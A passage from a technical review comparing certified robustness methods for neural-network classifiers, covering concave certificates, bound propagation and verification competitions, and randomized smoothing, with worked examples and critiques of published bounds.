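The estimates are fast to compute, taking 1.46 seconds for a batch of 100 images on the largest architecture tested, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues call the results certified bounds, but these can be false. In their own experiments at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, the lower bound on the surviving accuracy was, for some RobustBench networks, higher than the accuracy left by an actual attack. They state that their results are valid for small attacks and warn that users may apply them outside that range. The estimates are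 suitable for quickly screening many networks, but not as a guarantee.

### Concave certificates

Chu's concave certificate avoids both the linear growth and the missing remainder. It bounds the rise in average loss by $C(\rho)$, where $C$ is the curve described earlier, the lowest concave curve on or above the largest rise in loss that any one input can reach at each squared distance.

By construction, moving any input at a transport cost $c$ raises its loss by at most $C(c)$. Because $C$ is concave, the average of $C(c)$ over a transport plan is at most $C$ of the average cost. The average cost is at most $\rho$, so the average loss rises by at most $C(\rho)$. This proof uses no derivatives, and it gives the Lipschitz bound as a special case when the loss has a fixed maximum slope.

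Chu also gives a lower bound, which comes from an explicit attack. For each input, the adversary picks a squared distance $u \ge \rho$ and moves a share $\rho/u$ of that input's mass by $\sqrt u$, which costs exactly $\rho$. Let $\Delta_i(t)$ be the largest rise in loss from moving input $i$ by at most $t$. Choosing the best $u$ for each input and averaging the results gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{u\ge\rho}\;\frac{\rho}{u}\,\Delta_i(\sqrt u).$$

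In the example with two inputs and a budget of 0.05, the true worst-case rise is 0.184. The upper bound is 0.249, and the lower bound is only 0.148 because the attack gives both inputs the same budget.

For a population of one input, the upper bound is exact. In the original sine example, it gives a worst-case loss of 1 at a radius of 3, where the smoothness bound gives 2.95. The upper bound can never exceed the largest possible rise in loss, so in principle it stays informative at radii where the smoothness certificate is already vacuous.

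That advantage requires at least an upper bound on the largest rise in loss at every distance, whereas WRM requires only one number, $L$, and a search over a function with a single peak. The exact rise is often intractable for deep networks, so Chu uses an "adversarial score" instead. This concave function $F(t)$, computed layer by layer, gives an upper bound on how far an output can move when the input moves by $t$.

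For a layer of $n$ tanh neurons and Euclidean distance, the score is $F(t) = 2\sqrt n\,\tanh\big(t/(2\sqrt n)\big)$. It levels off at $2\sqrt n$ because each neuron's output lies between $-1$ and 1. A Lipschitz bound for the same layer is $t$, which does not level off. With 16 neurons, the score is 0.995 at $t = 1$ and 6.1 at $t = 8$. The saturation therefore matters only when the values inside the network shift by a distance of several units, and a wider layer requires a larger shift.

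For a network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units and three weight matrices of norm 3, the output scores can move by up to 27 at an input radius of 1 under the Lipschitz bound, and by up to 19 under the adversarial score. Both bounds are far too large to rule out any error. At a radius of 0.02, they are 0.54 and just under 0.54. The adversarial score is therefore noticeably tighter only at radii where neither bound is informative. For ReLU units, linear layers and cross-entropy, the adversarial score of each layer equals its Lipschitz bound, so a standard ReLU classifier gains nothing from using it.

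*Concave Certificates* tests its certificate in a small experiment that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid for 1,000 points in the road network, using each point's two coordinates. The model has two layers of 16 tanh units and uses the absolute error as its loss. The adversary may also change the target values, at a cost of $10^{-4}$ per unit, whereas WRM forbids changes to labels. At radii up to 0.001, the adversarial score stayed below the Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less during training than the first-order estimate. Chu plots these comparisons but does not tabulate the values.

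A second experiment trains convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, but it measures the gap between training and test accuracy and computes no certificates. The paper therefore provides no evidence that the method widens the usable radius for a deep image classifier. For such networks, both the Lipschitz bound and the adversarial score still depend on how tightly one can bound each layer's effect.

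## Comparison with bound propagation

Bounds built from layer norms are loose because they use the worst case at every layer and for every input. Bound propagation starts from one input and a set of permitted changes, then bounds the values each unit can take, layer by layer. If these bounds guarantee that the correct label's score stays above every other score, the network classifies the input correctly under every permitted change. This per-input certificate needs no smoothness constant.

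### Intervals

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, and let the clean input be $(1, 0)$. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1, so $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. The hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2).$$

The margin is the correct label's score minus the other label's score, $m = 2.1 + h_1 - h_2$. At the clean input, the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal 1, so the margin is 2.1. The network classifies an input correctly wherever the margin is positive.

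Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 3, so both units lie between 0 and 3 after the ReLU. The margin is therefore at least $2.1 + 0 - 3 = -0.9$, which doesn't prove that it is positive.

The network is in fact safe here. The interval calculation allows $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 3$ at the same time, but $h_2$ reaches 3 only at $x = (2, -1)$, where $h_1$ is 1. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same inputs, and each layer loses more of this information. But they are fast to compute, taking about as long as two ordinary forward passes.

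### Linear bounds

A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of by constants. Suppose the value $a$ entering a ReLU lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$. Then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \max(0,a) \;\le\; \frac{u(a-\ell)}{u-\ell} \qquad\text{for any } \alpha\in[0,1].$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit is linear over the range and needs no approximation.

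In the example, $\ell=-1$ and $u=3$ for both units. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$:

$$m \;\ge\; 2.1 + \alpha(x_1+x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1-x_2+1).$$

With $\alpha=0.75$, the terms in $x_1$ cancel, leaving $m \ge 1.35 + 1.5x_2$, which is at least $-0.15$. This bound is much better than $-0.9$, but it still does not prove that $m$ is positive.

By duality, every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, just as every penalty $\gamma$ gives a valid distributional bound. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) start from a linear program with a variable for every unit, which would take too long to solve for each image and each rival label. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, and evaluating one takes a single backward pass through a slightly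 modified network. They set $\alpha = u/(u-\ell)$, which in this example is 0.75 and happens to be the best choice. In a deep network, they compute $\ell$ and $u$ one layer at a time, from the first layer to the output, using the bounds already found to bound the next layer.

Wong and Kolter report that bounds that limit each layer's expansion separately are typically worse than theirs by many orders of magnitude. Their method also adapts easily to other norms. A linear function with weights $w$ can fall by at most $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights if no coordinate of the clean input changes by more than $r$, and by at most $r$ times the Euclidean length of $w$ if the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most $r$.

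### Branching

To settle the example, split the problem according to whether the second ReLU is on or off.

- If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, then $h_2$ equals $x_1-x_2$ exactly. Since $h_1\ge x_1+x_2$, the margin is at least $2.1+2x_2$, which is at least 0.1.
- If $x_1-x_2<0$, then $h_2=0$ and the margin is at least 2.1.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the certificate holds. The value 0.1 is also exact, because the network attains it at $(2,-1)$.

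| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | $-0.9$ |
| Linear bounds | $-0.15$ |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.1 |

Branch and bound repeats this step. It picks a unit whose range spans zero, splits on it, recomputes the bounds and discards every part in which the margin is already positive. In exact arithmetic, the search on a ReLU network must end with either a proof or a counterexample. But as with Reluplex, the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of undecided units, so the search often runs out of time before it finishes.

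### Certified training

Bounds of this kind can be useless on a network that wasn't trained with them in mind. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) demonstrated this in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* with a different relaxation, a semidefinite program (an optimization over matrices without negative eigenvalues) for networks with one hidden layer. The program bounds the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the permitted region. This bound depends only on the weights, so one computation per pair of classes works for every image. Certifying a trained ten-class network took around eight hours in total.

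They compared their bound with Wong and Kolter's on two MNIST networks of the same architecture, with 500 hidden units. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1.

| Training minimized | Error under a projected gradient descent attack | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound was informative only for the network trained on it, although neither network's accuracy collapsed under attack. A third network, trained with adversarial examples, had an error of only 11% under the attack, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far higher.

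Certified training minimizes the upper bound itself, so it favors weights that make the network both robust and easy to verify. One way to do this is to reduce the number of units whose input range spans zero. In the example, cutting the permitted change from 1 to 0.4 keeps both ReLU inputs between 0.2 and 1.8, so the linear bounds become exact without splitting.

Raghunathan and colleagues also argue for training on an upper bound. Hard-budget adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can drift towards weights for which the attack works badly. A loose upper bound raises the objective, so training on one tends to avoid weights that make the bound loose. WRM largely avoids the problem of weak attacks when $\gamma$ is above $L/2$, because its search finds the surrogate almost exactly. But WRM's objective does not keep a provable bound on $L$ small, so a WRM-trained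 network may still be hard to certify.

Architecture also affects the comparison. Wong and Kolter's method handles deep convolutional networks, and they used one to prove an MNIST test error below 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, whereas the semidefinite method's 35% was for a network with a single fully connected hidden layer. But certified training is not always necessary. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, derived a tighter relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

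### The two certificates side by side

| | Distributional certificate from WRM | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the claim | Average loss or error on every population within budget $\rho$ | The prediction at every point within radius $r$ of one input |
| Distance | Squared Euclidean distance in the experiments | Usually the maximum norm; others are possible |
| Activations | Smooth ones only | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and others |
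| Labels | Needed to bound the true loss or error | Needed to prove correctness, but not stability |
| Cost per input | About 15 gradient steps, once $L$ is known | From a few passes to minutes or more with branching |
| Network size | Small MNIST network in the original paper | Image classifiers with millions of parameters in competitions |
| Failure | A high bound, with no particular input at fault | "Unknown", or a counterexample |

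Wong and Kolter detect attacks using the fact that a certificate does not depend on the true label. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most $r$ and changes the network's prediction. The original image lies within $r$ of the altered one and has a different prediction, so no valid method can certify the altered image at radius $r$. Rejecting every input without a certificate therefore catches every such attack. It also rejects some harmless inputs, because they lie near a decision boundary or the bound is loose.

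If linear bounds alone fail to certify an input, it may or may not be vulnerable, as the example showed. Branching can determine which, given enough time. For WRM, a high sample bound at the achieved budget $\hat\rho$ means that perturbations within that budget do produce a high loss, but at much larger budgets the bound may come mostly from the term $\gamma\rho$.

If $L$ is too low, WRM's certificate can be false, whereas loose bounds in bound propagation only leave some true properties unproven. Bugs or rounding errors can still make bound propagation's proofs wrong, so its users have to trust the software.

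The early papers on each approach say little about the other. Wong and Kolter write that it is "not clear how to translate" WRM's guarantee into one against norm-bounded attacks, but they credit WRM with generalization guarantees that their own work does not address. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* does not mention WRM. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* acknowledges that convex relaxations have had some success but suggests that they may be difficult to scale to large networks.

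Wong and Kolter's objection is too strong for Euclidean attacks, because a distributional certificate also bounds the average loss under hard-budget attacks of radius $\sqrt\rho$. But the objection is right in practice for the attacks in their experiments. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, which requires a budget $\rho$ of 7.84. At WRM's MNIST penalty $\gamma$ of about 0.37, the $\gamma\rho$ term alone is 2.9, more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing.

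### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Bound propagation now scales much further than it did in 2018. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest between thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest had 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent. A deliberately simple entry, which ran an attack and then linear bounds without branching, came ninth.

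The contest included several image classifiers. The time limits below are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total budget.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Problems | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
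| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes these benchmarks in more detail. The transformers must withstand changes of up to 1/255 to every colour value, and they classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

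The competition ranks verifiers, and the share of problems a tool solves does not measure a classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. To keep the contest difficult, the benchmark's designers removed the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images that basic linear bounds could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. A tool could therefore solve few of the remaining problems even if the network had a high certified accuracy on the full test set.

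The rules also discourage unreliable proofs. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Every problem in the 2025 version of one benchmark, SoundnessBench, had a hidden counterexample, so a tool that claimed a proof there almost certainly had a bug. Such tests matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. The team behind vibecheck, which came second in 2026, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

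These results can't be compared directly with WRM's certificates because the networks, norms and bounded quantities all differ. Singla and Feizi came closer to a fair comparison by testing curvature certificates and CROWN on the same sigmoid networks, though both certificates were for single inputs. CROWN's certificates weakened far less as depth increased, which suggests that bound propagation has the advantage on deeper networks unless training keeps the curvature low.

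### From verified inputs to a distributional certificate

Per-input certificates can be converted into a distributional one. Suppose that a share $v$ of the population is verified correct within Euclidean radius $r$. Take any population within budget $\rho$ and a transport plan with an average cost of at most $\rho$. A moved input can be misclassified only if the original was not verified or if it moved farther than $r$. The unverified inputs make up a share $1-v$, and the budget lets at most $\rho/r^2$ of the mass move farther than $r$. Therefore

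$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\text{error}(P) \;\le\; 1-v+\frac{\rho}{r^2}.$$

With $v=0.9$, $r=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the worst-case error is at most $0.1+0.01=11\%$. The argument relies on the fact that transport cannot change labels. It does not require a smooth loss, so it gives ReLU networks a distributional certificate. The conversion does not work in reverse, because a bound on average error does not identify which inputs are safe.

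| Budget $\rho$ | Radius $\sqrt\rho$ | Bound on error for $v=0.9$, $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 100% |

No better bound follows from $v$ and $r$ alone, because every unverified input might already be misclassified and every verified one might have an error just beyond $r$. An adversary could then get arbitrarily close to the bound.

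Knowing a separate certified radius $r_i$ for each input allows a tighter bound. Set $r_i=0$ for inputs without a certificate. An error at input $i$ costs at least $r_i^2$, so the surrogate for the error indicator is at most $\max(0,\,1-\gamma r_i^2)$. Duality gives, for every $\gamma\ge0$,

$$\text{error}(P) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(0,\,1-\gamma r_i^2)\big].$$

The simple conversion follows from setting $\gamma=1/r^2$. Suppose that 10% of inputs are unverified, 30% have a certified radius of 1 and 60% have a radius of 2. At a budget of 0.4, the simple formula gives a bound of 50% whether $r$ is 1 or 2, while the new formula gives 42.5% at $\gamma=0.25$. An adversary who needs exactly those distances would reach 42.5% by using 0.3 of the budget on the inputs at distance 1 and the remaining 0.1 on another 2.5% at distance 2.

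The choice of norm can make the converted certificate weak. Wong and Kolter's MNIST result verifies at least 94.2% of test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A Euclidean move of length 0.1 changes no pixel by more than 0.1, so these images are also verified at $r=0.1$. The bound on test-set error is then 6.8% at a budget of 0.0001, 15.8% at 0.001 and vacuous at 0.01. If the transport cost is instead the squared largest pixel change, the same formula applies with both radii measured per pixel, and a Wasserstein radius of 0.03 gives an error bound of 14.8%. This bound is proven, whereas WRM is only a heuristic for that cost because its theory does not cover it.

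For squared Euclidean cost, the converted bound on error rises by $1/r^2$ per unit of budget and WRM's by $\gamma/\ln2$. At WRM's MNIST penalty of about 0.37, bound propagation would have to verify images out to a radius of 1.37 to match WRM's rate. However, the converted bound starts at $1-v$, with no contribution from verified images, while every image with a positive loss adds to WRM's bound.

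So far, $v$ has been the share for the whole population. If $\hat v$ is the verified share of $n$ fresh held-out inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $\rho$ at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\text{error}(P) \;\le\; 1-\hat v+\frac{\rho}{r^2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 99.9% confidence, the 11% in the example becomes 12.9% with 10,000 inputs and 16.9% with 1,000. As with the earlier held-out certificate, the user must fix the network and the radius $r$ before drawing these inputs.

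With a limit of 100 seconds per image, verifying 10,000 images could take up to 278 hours on one machine, far longer than WRM's gradient searches. A user can shorten this by running linear bounds first and branching only on the images that remain undecided. Stopping early is safe because an image without a proof counts as unverified.

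## Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy with the network, and returns the most common label. It needs only the network's predicted labels, whereas bound propagation needs every weight. It gives a per-input certificate in Euclidean distance for a network of any size or architecture.

### Voting over noisy copies

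Call the original network the base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to $x+z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p > 1/2$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ keeps that label everywhere within

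$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

Moving the input by $\delta$ moves every noisy copy by $\delta$. Of all the classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the original copies, the one most vulnerable to this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance of $1.28\sigma$ from the original input in the direction of $\delta$, and gives the other 10%, which lie beyond it, a different label. After the move, the top label's share is $\Phi(1.28 - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which falls to one half when $\|\delta\| = 1.28\sigma$. No other classifier in this group loses the top label at a smaller shift, so the radius is valid for every such $f$. It is also the largest radius that can be certified from $p$ alone in a two-class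 problem, because $f$ might be this classifier.

### Sampling cost and failure probability

The true probability of the top label is unknown for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. This bound replaces $p$ in the formula. If it is one half or less, the program abstains.

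In the randomized smoothing experiments, the chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.001 per image. Over 10,000 test images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average.

The sample size also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the limit is $3.20\sigma$. Certifying large radii therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

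Certification with randomized smoothing took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. By comparison, WRM's search takes about 15 gradient steps per input.

The guarantee covers $g$ but not $f$ run without noise. Because $g$ can only be estimated by sampling, a deployed system takes a shorter vote and abstains when the result is too close. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote of 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images, while using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where the top label's share may be barely above one half and the system may abstain even though $g$ has not changed its answer.

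The base classifier must also handle heavy noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a noise vector with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images.

### Results from 2026

Some recent work tries to avoid the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the distribution of labels under noise, then uses a one-time conformal calibration on held-out data to turn the predictions into radii. Conformal guarantees normally assume that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration data, and an attacker who picks the input can break that assumption.

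*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula. It reports nearly ten times faster certification and the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values.

| Radius | New method | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.3% | 69.8% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 59.4% |
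| 2 | 78.4% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 29.2% |

These radii guarantee much less than Euclidean radii of the same size. A Euclidean move of length $r$ can change the colour values by a total of $55r$, so a radius of 3 in this table guarantees a Euclidean radius of only about 0.054. The method also passes the noise through a locally linearized version of the network, which can differ from the real network over the range of the noise. The figures therefore depend on an approximation that is not used in the half-space proof.

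*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examines a published method that filters out some noisy copies before the vote. The test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 100 copies for selection and 10,000 for estimation. The chosen label was correct for 76.03% of images with the filter and 78.67% without it. These are accuracies on clean images, not certified accuracies at a radius.

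The paper also points out that the theorem behind the filter uses different probabilities from its proof, which works with the joint probability that a copy survives the filter and gets a given label. Suppose 10% of copies survive, 9.5% with the top label and 0.5% with another. The top label's share of the surviving copies is 95%, which would suggest a radius of $1.64\sigma$, but the joint probabilities justify only $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.095) - \Phi^{-1}(0.005)\big) \approx 0.63\sigma$.

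### Noise as a source of smoothness

Noise can also supply the smoothness that WRM needs, even for ReLU networks. Let $\hat\ell(x)$ be the average of the loss $\ell(x+z)$ over the noise. Yang and colleagues state that if the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, then $\hat\ell$ has a smoothness constant of at most

$$L \le \frac{2M}{\sigma^2}.$$

The published proof contains an error. It uses $\sigma^2$ for the average squared length of the noise, which is $d\sigma^2$ in $d$ dimensions. With the correct value, the same argument gives a bound that grows with $d$. A more direct calculation rescues the result. Along any unit vector $u$, the curvature of the averaged loss is

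$$u^\top\nabla^2\hat\ell(x)\,u = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x+z)\Big(\frac{(u\cdot z)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\Big)\Big].$$

The expression is largest when the loss equals $M$ wherever the factor in large brackets is positive and 0 elsewhere, which gives $0.484M/\sigma^2$. Because that factor has mean zero, the minimum is $-0.484M/\sigma^2$. The claimed bound is therefore true, but about four times larger than necessary.

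The result covers cross-entropy only if the user caps the loss or restricts the network's outputs. The error indicator qualifies, with $M = 1$. It jumps at the decision boundary, but its average over the noise is smooth.

The curvature bound captures only part of what the noise guarantees. In the earlier example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a top-label probability of 0.9, the half-space argument certifies a radius of 0.64. The curvature bound, combined with only the error probability of 0.1 and the steepest slope possible at that probability (0.35), guarantees that the error probability stays below one half out to a radius of 0.49 with the sharper constant and only 0.28 with the published one.

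### Noisy adversarial training

Yang and colleagues combine the noise with WRM's penalty. For $n$ training examples and $r$ noisy copies of each, their training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{nr}\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_x\;\sum_{j=1}^r\Big[\ell(\theta; x+z_{ij}, y_i) - \gamma\|x+z_{ij}-x_i\|^2\Big].$$

The adversary chooses one point $x$ for all the noisy copies, so it has to raise the average loss around that point. Each ascent step draws $r$ noise vectors, averages the gradients of the penalized loss at the noisy copies, and moves $x$ by that average. After $K$ steps, the program updates the parameters with the loss gradient averaged over noisy copies of the final point. With the default $K = r = 4$, the search takes 16 gradient computations per example, about as many as in WRM.

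The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On MNIST, with $\gamma = 1.5$, the method's accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack was 98.29%, barely above the best competitor's 98.26%. The differences were much larger on the other two datasets, where the attack radius was about 0.92.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, attacked |
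|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and penalized adversary | 85.44% | 66.93% | 59.63% | 45.89% |
| TRADES (adversarial training with a clean-accuracy term) | 79.53% | 50.43% | 56.72% | 34.90% |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training of a smoothed classifier) | 80.06% | 48.71% | 56.64% | 33.00% |
| Noise only | 88.50% | 22.99% | 59.96% | 20.63% |
| Hard-budget adversarial training | 91.90% | 0.88% | 63.66% | 4.66% |

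On networks with ELU activations, the method also beat WRM at every penalty tested on all three datasets, though the paper shows these results only in plots. The method did better with ReLU than with ELU. At an attack radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.66% with ReLU and 54.65% with ELU, so removing WRM's restriction on activations had a practical benefit.

Some of the comparisons look unreliable. Hard-budget adversarial training kept only 33.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.40, while the RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues tested averaged 75.78% at a radius of 0.5. The hard-budget baseline was probably poorly tuned. The new method's figures are also surprisingly high. With $\gamma = 0.25$, it kept 76.19% accuracy at a radius of 1.53, only four points below its clean accuracy. The model may really be this robust, or the attack may fail against a noisy classifier.

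The certified results are much less impressive. Yang and colleagues also computed certified accuracy with the radius formula for randomized smoothing. According to their plots, the method was close to SmoothAdv on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it was level with or slightly below stability training, an earlier method that trains on noisy copies without an adversary. They used $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, and at that noise level 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.38. Such certificates therefore cannot confirm the accuracies in the table, which come from attacks at radius 0.92.

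### Where the smoothed bound runs out

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty threshold of $L/2$ is $100M$ using the published constant and about $24M$ using the sharper one. The experiments use penalties $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 5. For even $\gamma = 5$ to meet the lower threshold, the loss could not exceed 0.21, while random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The theory therefore does not show that the search objective had a single peak in these experiments. The real curvature may be lower than the bound, but the certificate the paper plots for MNIST is an estimate.

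Raising the penalty to the threshold makes the search reliable but the certificate weak. At $\gamma = L/2 = M/\sigma^2$, the term $\gamma\rho$ reaches $M$, the highest possible loss, when $\rho = \sigma^2$. The bound is therefore vacuous at a radius of $\sigma$, or $2.03\sigma$ with the sharper constant. More noise increases this radius but also lowers accuracy.

This calculation counts only the distance that the adversary moves the input. The budget of Yang and colleagues runs from the original population to the noisy, perturbed one. For independent noise,

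$$\mathbb{E}\|x+z-x_0\|^2 = \|x-x_0\|^2 + d\sigma^2,$$

so the noise itself uses about $d\sigma^2$ of the budget. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 30.7, equivalent to a radius of 5.5. The paper reports a radius of 0.92 for $\gamma = 1.5$, although its formula for the radius includes the noise. That figure presumably measures only the adversary's movement.

The same accounting affects two of the paper's theoretical claims. It proves that, at the same budget, the worst-case loss is no higher with noise than without. This is true because the ordinary adversary could also choose a noisy population. But the noise uses much of the budget, so the comparison does not show that smoothing makes a network more robust to an adversary of fixed strength.

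The upper bound also needs a correction. The theorem measures the budget by the optimal transport plan, but its proof assumes that the noise is independent of the original input, which may not hold under that plan. Suppose the original population is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the adversary moves every input to the centre. Adding the noise restores the original population, so the Wasserstein distance from it is zero. If the loss is $M$ everywhere, the theorem gives a bound of $M + \gamma(\rho - d\sigma^2)$, which is below the true loss when $\rho < d\sigma^2$.

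One can fix this by applying the ordinary duality bound to the noise-averaged loss $\hat\ell$ and letting $\rho$ measure only the adversary's movement. This gives a valid distributional certificate for $\hat\ell$, subject to the limits on radius above.

### Certifying accuracy under distribution shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use noise to bound population accuracy without a penalty or a gradient search. Their classifier adds noise to each input once and returns the base classifier's answer, with no vote. Let $\hat a(x,y)$ be the probability that this answer is correct. If the average distance between the original population $P_0$ and a shifted population $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and labels cannot change, then for Gaussian noise

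$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\hat a] - \mathbb{E}_P[\hat a]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big) = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1.$$

The proof starts with a transport plan that pairs each original input with its shifted version. The noise distributions around the two inputs overlap, and accuracy can differ only on the part that does not overlap. The size of that part is the total variation distance between the distributions. For Gaussian noise, the error function gives this distance exactly. The function is concave, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance between paired inputs. The general theorem allows other kinds of noise, as long as a concave function of the distance between inputs bounds the total variation.

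This has the same form as Chu's concave certificate, but here the noise bounds the rise at each distance for any network.

The theorem limits average distance, whereas WRM limits average squared distance. Any population within WRM's budget $\rho$ has an average distance of at most $\sqrt\rho$, so the theorem applies to it with $\varepsilon = \sqrt\rho$. The table compares the resulting rise in error with the $\gamma\rho$ term of the smoothness certificate for the noise-averaged error, using the lowest penalty $\gamma$ the theory permits. The smoothness figures exclude the surrogates, which would increase them.

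| Radius $\sqrt\rho$ | $\gamma\rho$, published $L$ | $\gamma\rho$, sharper $L$ | Largest rise in error under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25\sigma$ | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 25% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| $\sigma$ | 100% | 24% | 38.3% |
| $2\sigma$ | over 100% | 97% | 68.3% |

The theorem's bound on the rise levels off below 100%, so it can remain informative at radii where the smoothness certificate is vacuous. At small radii, the theorem's bound may be looser than the certificate because it ignores how the network behaves around the data.

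The certificate is also quick to compute. Kumar and colleagues computed it in about 25 seconds from 100,000 noisy samples at 99.9% confidence, not much longer than Cohen and colleagues needed to certify one CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the sample presumably reuses them. If so, the confidence level applies to the test set, not the wider population.

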